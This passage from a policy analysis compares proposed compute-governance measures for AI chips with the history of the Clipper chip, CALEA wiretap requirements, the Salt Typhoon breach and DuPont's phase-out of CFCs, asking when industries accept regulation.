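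Stewart Baker, the NSA's former chief lawyer, said that nobody had examined the companies' claim closely. He suggested that the keys for a product sold in Turkey could have been held there, under Turkish courts. But the companies did have some evidence of foreign competition. A 1993 trade association survey found 143 foreign encryption products on the market, compared with 133 American ones. That is much better evidence than chip makers offered in 2025 against the Diffusion Rule.

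The chip therefore failed mainly for lack of buyers, while industry pressure best explains why the government abandoned key escrow as a policy. The flaw damaged the government's reputation for competence, but the government kept the policy for three more years.

The NSA kept trying to read encrypted data after this defeat. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 described a covert programme, begun around 2000, to break or weaken commercial encryption, partly by influencing standards and companies' designs. Jarvis and Martin think losing the public argument may have led the NSA to invest more in secret methods. If so, the companies' resistance replaced a policy that Congress and the public could debate with one they did not know about.

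### What the telephone companies won in CALEA

No member of Congress sponsored the FBI's first proposal for wiretap-ready networks, made in 1992. The House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994) contrasts a new, narrower bill with that proposal, which covered every provider of electronic communications and so nearly every business and institution in the country. Both chambers passed the new bill by voice vote in October 1994.

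Under the U.S. *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, a carrier that receives a court order must be able to quickly isolate one customer's communications and let the government intercept only those. Carriers and privacy groups obtained several concessions in return for accepting this duty.

| Issue | Concession in 1994 | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Congress authorised $500 million, mainly to adapt equipment installed by 1 January 1995 | Carriers generally pay for newer equipment |
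| Online services | The law exempts "information services", such as email | Regulators added broadband access and some internet telephony in 2005 |
| Technical standards | A carrier that follows a suitable industry-written standard complies with the law | The FBI challenged the first standard, and regulators added to it |
| Design | Law enforcement may not require a specific design or prohibit a feature | Unchanged |
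| Encryption | A carrier must decrypt a call only if it supplied the encryption and has the key | Unchanged |

The limit on design powers, preserved in the U.S. Code (2003), also protects equipment makers. The FBI can insist that a switch be able to deliver a call, but it cannot tell the manufacturer how to build the switch or stop it from selling a new feature. Kehl and colleagues point out that Congress went further on encryption, stating in its explanation of the law that a carrier may offer encryption for which it keeps no key. Congress thus refused to require through CALEA the access to encryption keys that the White House was still seeking through Clipper.

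These exemptions probably explain much of why CALEA passed. The online and software companies that feared losing foreign sales had little reason to fight a law that did not cover them. The telephone companies it covered served American customers, worked under federal and state regulation, and had helped police with wiretaps for decades. Since every carrier had the same duty, none could lose customers to a domestic rival that was harder to tap. The FBI's case was also easier to make because it was asking to keep an ability it already had.

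### Missed deadlines and a wider law

Carriers were supposed to comply by 25 October 1998. The industry published its standard in December 1997, but the FBI wanted nine more features, and privacy groups thought the standard already gave police too much. The dispute went to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies. The commission said it had to balance helping lawful wiretaps, protecting privacy and not holding back new technology. The FCC (1999) required six of the nine features. In 2000, a federal appeals court sent four of the six back to the FCC, finding that it had not properly considered their cost or effect on privacy. The FCC then reinstated all four.

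The final deadline for these upgrades was 30 June 2002 (Congressional Research Service, 2007), nearly four years after the original one. The industry gained from the delay but did not cause all of it. Companies were allowed to write the standard and finished it within about three years. Much of the remaining time was spent on the FBI's demand for more than it included.

Cost was a separate dispute. If the government did not pay to adapt an old switch, the law treated the switch as compliant until the carrier replaced or substantially upgraded it, so carriers had good reason to wait for the money. For anything installed after 1 January 1995, the carrier had to pay unless it could persuade the FCC that compliance was not reasonably achievable. With each year of delay, carriers bought more new equipment, so the concession for old switches, which had looked generous in 1994, covered less of the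 network and became less valuable.

The exemption for online services also shrank. In 2004 the Justice Department and the FBI asked the FCC to extend CALEA to the internet, and in 2005 the FCC applied it to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that can exchange calls with ordinary numbers. The FCC used a provision that let it cover any service that had replaced a substantial part of local telephone service. It had just classified broadband as an information service under a different law, which seemed to exempt broadband from CALEA. Universities, technology companies and privacy groups sued, but an appeals court upheld the extension two to one in 2006. Providers had to comply by May 2007, mostly at their own expense.

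CALEA still does not cover email, private networks or messaging apps whose users call each other without using the telephone network. The FBI has argued since the 2010s that these exemptions leave investigators unable to read much of what suspects write. Congress has not extended the law, so its 1994 concession still applies to the services that have grown most since then.

The FBI's original warning took longer to come true than the bureau had expected. Blaze reports that police encountered encryption in only six of the 3,194 wiretaps in the government's report for 2010, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. The figure somewhat understates the problem, because police may not request a wiretap they expect to be useless. It also predates the spread of messaging apps that encrypt everything by default.

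### Salt Typhoon and the security objection

Critics of both plans had warned that others could exploit access built for the police. In an early example, unknown intruders switched on the wiretapping software in Vodafone's Greek network in 2004 and 2005 and listened to more than 100 mobile phones, including the prime minister's. Vodafone had not bought the wiretapping option, but its supplier had included parts of the software in an upgrade.

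In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government, a group Microsoft had named Salt Typhoon, had entered the networks of several American carriers and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed the following month that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a limited number of people in government and politics, and copied information covered by law enforcement requests. By the end of the year the White House had counted at least nine affected American carriers. A list of wiretap targets can show a foreign government which of its spies the FBI has found.

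In April 2025 Blaze, by then a professor at Georgetown University, told a House subcommittee that something like Salt Typhoon had been inevitable. Susan Landau, a computer scientist who has studied wiretapping since the 1990s, also blamed CALEA for making such a breach likely. They were right that the law had created a valuable target in every carrier's network, and it made the breach more damaging. But the carriers might well have been hacked without it. Officials have not said publicly that the hackers got in through the wiretap systems, and carriers also had old equipment and poorly protected accounts. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a House investigation which found that Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment and connections in the United States, including one network that appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's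 servers.

Federal agencies drew a narrower conclusion than the researchers did. In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and others at high risk to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, which a carrier cannot read even for the police. The FBI recommended "responsibly managed encryption", its term for encryption that still allows access with a court order. Neither agency called for repealing CALEA.

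In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA itself required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception. The carriers' trade associations asked the FCC to reconsider, and under new leadership it withdrew the ruling that November, arguing that the ruling was unlawful and ineffective and that carriers had already agreed to improve their security. The change of leadership explains the reversal at least as well as the lobbying does. In September 2026, after the Salt Typhoon hacks, senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz proposed a replacement in which a group from government and industry would write voluntary best practices (Starks, 2026), supported by independent certification (DiMolfetta, 2026). If the bill passes, carriers will still have a binding duty to make wiretaps possible but only voluntary guidance on much of the work of keeping intruders out.

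### How well the comparison fits AI chips

Nvidia's 2025 statement against kill switches, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, calls Clipper a "debacle" and claims that its flaws could have let malicious parties tamper with the software. The flaw Blaze found let a user escape police access, but it did not allow such tampering or give outsiders any new power over anyone's calls. Nvidia's objection to a central weakness is better supported, since the Sessions briefing itself acknowledged that anyone who obtained the list of keys might be able to listen without authority.

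Checking where a chip is does not create the same danger, because the server that times the chip's reply does not need to hold the chip's secret key. A thief who broke into the server might learn where chips are, but could not use that information to read a hospital's data or copy an AI model. A flaw in the checking software itself, which the bill's critics have raised, is the more serious risk.

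Blaze's discovery is more relevant as a warning about evasion. Clipper had to work even if the telephone's owner tried to defeat it, and it failed because the receiving chip could not distinguish a genuine block from a lucky guess. A location check must also withstand the owner, who may have thousands of chips in a warehouse and months to experiment. Engineers can easily avoid a short checksum, but they cannot assume the design has no other weaknesses.

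CALEA is a closer comparison for the records that such checks produce. The Chip Security Act would permit a register of exported chips, and an intruder who copied it could learn where American allies keep their computing power, much as Salt Typhoon's hackers could learn whom the police were watching.

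## Chemical makers and the phase-out of CFCs

Telephone companies accepted wiretapping duties in return for money and exemptions. The makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) changed their position more completely. DuPont, the largest, resisted limits for 12 years, then backed an international treaty in 1986 and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs. Like AI chips, CFCs came from a few large producers, so DuPont's reasons for changing may help predict whether Nvidia or the cloud companies could make a similar change.

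### What CFCs were for, and what they did

General Motors' laboratories discovered CFCs in the 1920s, and DuPont sold them under the name Freon. They were cheap, had low toxicity and did not burn. Manufacturers first used them to cool refrigerators, and later to propel aerosol sprays, blow plastic foam and clean electronic circuits.

CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light then breaks them apart and frees chlorine (Cl), which attacks ozone (O₃), the gas that absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation:

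Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom again, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. More ultraviolet light then reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, published this theory in 1974. If they were right, waiting for proof would do lasting damage. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) cites an estimate that even if all emissions stopped immediately, ozone loss would roughly double over the next decade or two, and recovery would then take 50 to 100 years.

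### Resistance from 1974 to 1986

The chemical companies put $3 million to $5 million into academic research and told Congress that it could safely wait two or three years for the results, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). DuPont warned that industries connected with CFCs employed 200,000 Americans, but it also publicly promised to stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health. Some of the campaign was personal, with the trade magazine Aerosol Age suggesting that Rowland and Molina were Soviet agents (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*).

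Consumers acted before the federal government did. In 1975 the household products company SC Johnson announced it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed, helped by cheaper propellants. By the time three federal agencies banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978, nearly every American company had switched. DuPont lost about a third of its CFC business, according to Smith (1998), while its main European rivals kept selling CFCs for aerosols.

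In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the limits to other uses. DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which brought together producers and the companies that bought from them. Regulation then stalled, probably for reasons that had little to do with the alliance. Maxwell and Briscoe point out that the public had lost interest after the aerosol ban and that the Reagan administration disliked the plan. New reports from the National Academy of Sciences had also lowered the predicted ozone loss from more than 10% to between 2% and 4%.

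Research into substitutes stopped as well. DuPont spent $3 million to $4 million a year on it in the late 1970s, by Smith's figures, and nothing in the early 1980s. ICI, the main British producer, also stopped. According to Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone treaties, DuPont reported in 1979 that any substitute would cost at least twice as much and need ten years of research (Grist, 2011). When the EPA asked again in 1986, the company gave the same answer because it had done no more research. The pause in regulation had therefore delayed the technology that would make stricter rules practical.

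### From a freeze to a phase-out

In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which soon became known as the ozone hole. Other scientists had expected a slow decline over decades. In 1986 two DuPont scientists calculated that continued growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone under almost any assumptions.

In September 1986 DuPont called for a United Nations agreement to limit worldwide CFC emissions. It still saw no immediate danger at current levels and wanted to stop growth rather than cut production. It thought companies could be selling substitutes in volume in about five years if they had an incentive to develop them.

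DuPont had half of the US CFC market and 27% of the world market in 1985, according to Smith. But CFCs brought in only about $600 million a year. That was 2% of the company's revenue in 1987, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), and the profit margins were below average.

The Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries and the European Community signed in September 1987, went further than DuPont had proposed. Developed countries had to freeze CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels, then cut them by 20% in 1993 and another 30% in 1998. Members could not import CFCs from countries outside the treaty, so a producer gained little by moving there.

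DuPont supported the treaty but complained loudly about the cuts. Smith says it was already lobbying for stronger limits in this period, which is hard to reconcile with the company's letters. In February 1988 three senators reminded its chairman, Richard Heckert, of the promise from the 1970s. On 4 March he replied that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had already declined over the northern hemisphere. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* (1988) reports that Heckert wrote again on 24 March to say that DuPont would end production, but gave no date.

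### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont says it followed the science. The dates in March 1988 support this, and a DuPont scientist was the only industry member of the panel. The alliance's director, Kevin Fay, later testified that in 1980 the industry had expected research to disprove the theory. According to the physics organisation AIP, the industry changed its mind after taking part in a 1986 assessment. However, European producers had access to the same findings, and the French company Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. The new science therefore explains the timing of DuPont's decision better than it explains why DuPont acted before other producers.

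Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise profit. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with too many factories. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and expected only a few companies to have the skill to make them. Buyers could afford the increase. CFCs cost roughly $1.50 a kilogram in 1987, so the substitute would add between $6 and $13.50 to the cost of a refrigerator that needed one kilogram and sold for hundreds of dollars. Dialogue Earth adds that in 1980 DuPont had patented a way to make HFC-134a, the leading replacement. In 1988 the head of DuPont's Freon division spoke of "a billion-pound market".

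Parson says the crucial advances in CFC substitutes all came after governments had agreed on the 50% cut. He rejects the popular story that DuPont wanted a ban because it already had a secret breakthrough to sell, and traces that story to a 1993 paper that relied on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's rival. DuPont's spending fits his account, since it rose to more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. When DuPont announced the phase-out, HFC-134a still faced at least five years of safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* (1988). Another candidate had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals.

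The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because Maxwell and Briscoe also describe DuPont's progress by 1986 as limited. The company had no finished product, but it had good reason to think it could develop one before most competitors. It was only partly right. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or found ways to avoid cleaning circuits, which took away the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Congress also taxed the extra profit that producers could make as CFCs became scarce.

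Methyl bromide, a pesticide that also destroys ozone, is a useful comparison because the same treaty covers it. Gareau found that its producers, and the American strawberry and tomato growers who used it, fought the phase-out for economic reasons. The United States won exemptions that kept it in use beyond the 2005 deadline. The contrast with CFCs strongly suggests that having a profitable alternative affects whether producers resist a phase-out, but the cases also differ in other ways. Experts disagreed about how well the alternatives to methyl bromide worked, and growers had more to lose than a refrigerator company paying a few dollars extra for coolant.

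Fear of rules that applied only in the United States best explains the 1986 decision. American producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market after the aerosol ban, and DuPont had argued since 1980 that any further limits should be international. By 1986 EPA officials were calling for an immediate 85% cut. Fay and DuPont's environmental manager, Joe Steed, both thought strict domestic rules were certain to come unless the industry acted. A treaty would be milder and would also bind European competitors. The same fear may have contributed to the 1988 decision, because Congress was then considering a bill that went beyond the treaty.

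DuPont's reputation probably mattered more in 1988. The senators' letter had embarrassed a company that prided itself on its environmental record, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* (1988). DuPont denied that the letter affected its decision, but its vice-president for external affairs urged colleagues to announce the phase-out first, so that DuPont would get most of the credit. The German producer Hoechst, which Greenpeace had targeted, made a similar choice. CFCs accounted for 0.5% of its turnover, and its managers did not think them worth more bad publicity.

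Little evidence supports two other explanations. Fear of lawsuits is plausible, since DuPont had promised to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful, but Maxwell and Briscoe, who interviewed DuPont officials, do not mention it. A victim would also have struggled to trace a skin cancer to one company's chemicals. Some people have suggested DuPont wanted to replace products whose patents were running out, but the CFC patents had expired in the 1940s.

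### How the treaty became stricter

Governments repeatedly tightened the treaty. They can bring a deadline forward through an "adjustment", which takes effect within six months without ratification, as *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation* explains. Expert panels, which included people from industry, regularly reported on what had become technically possible. The table gives the deadlines for developed countries.

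| Meeting | CFCs | HCFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Cut by half by 1998 | Not covered |
| London, 1990 | End by 2000 | Voluntary end by 2040, or 2020 if possible |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End by 1996 | End most uses by 2020 and the rest by 2030 |
| Vienna, 1995 | No change | End by 2020, with supplies for existing equipment until 2030 |

Producers still exaggerated the difficulty of moving faster. In January 1990 DuPont testified that ending CFCs by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects such warnings. In October 1991 DuPont adopted 1996 as its own deadline, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) reported. It later planned to stop in 1994, until the US government asked it to continue for another year because American car makers had been slow to replace CFCs in air conditioners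 and feared a shortage.

By then the producers were mainly lobbying to protect the substitutes for CFCs. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) do 2% to 10% as much damage to ozone as CFCs. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. DuPont planned to meet up to 40% of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs, and it told Congress in 1990 that even the possibility of limits on HCFCs would discourage investment. Congress limited them anyway, but DuPont and Atochem won long deadlines in the treaty talks. Companies that made refrigerators and air conditioners helped them.

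The companies' choice of substitute also changed what governments wanted. ICI had invested more heavily in HFCs, and European governments began to push for an early phase-out of HCFCs. The United States, which had led the campaign against CFCs, now defended HCFCs.

Chemical makers did not control the whole market. Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German company to build refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons, and by 1996 this technology had 90% of the German household market. It made no headway in North America, where safety rules effectively kept it out and manufacturers had already chosen HFCs.

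DuPont later supported limits on HFCs too. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, a DuPont manager explained that the industry makes its money at the beginning and end of a product's life. In 2016 governments amended the treaty to reduce HFCs gradually. The alliance that producers founded in 1980 to resist limits now works on an orderly move away from HCFCs and HFCs, according to Climate Initiatives Platform's *Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy*.

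### Which conditions exist in compute

Compute is similarly concentrated among a few suppliers, and they disagree with one another as the chemical companies did. Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers for Nvidia's chips. Public promises could matter too, because legislators can quote Microsoft's 2023 offer to help identify AI customers, much as the senators quoted DuPont's pledge.

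Like DuPont, American cloud companies fear rules that bind only American firms. An international agreement on customer checks could reduce that fear if the main countries with large data centres joined. It would not help Nvidia with export controls on China, because those controls are meant to treat one country differently.

DuPont could give up CFCs without endangering the company, whereas AI chips bring in most of Nvidia's revenue. The evidence of harm also differs. Scientists could measure ozone from year to year, and producers' own experts could check the results. Nobody has a comparable measurement of the danger from unidentified cloud customers or smuggled chips, so companies can dispute the need for a rule for much longer.

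The most important difference is that compute-level duties do not create demand for a profitable substitute. When governments banned CFCs, refrigerator makers still needed a coolant, and DuPont could sell them a more expensive one. Nvidia has no other product to sell in place of a chip that the United States bans it from selling to China. Customer checks make a cloud service slightly more expensive to provide without giving the provider anything new to sell. In this respect, chip bans and customer checks are closer to the limits on methyl bromide.

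Location verification could become a partial exception if governments allowed verified chips into markets closed to unverified ones, but no version of the Chip Security Act up to June 2026 guaranteed such access.
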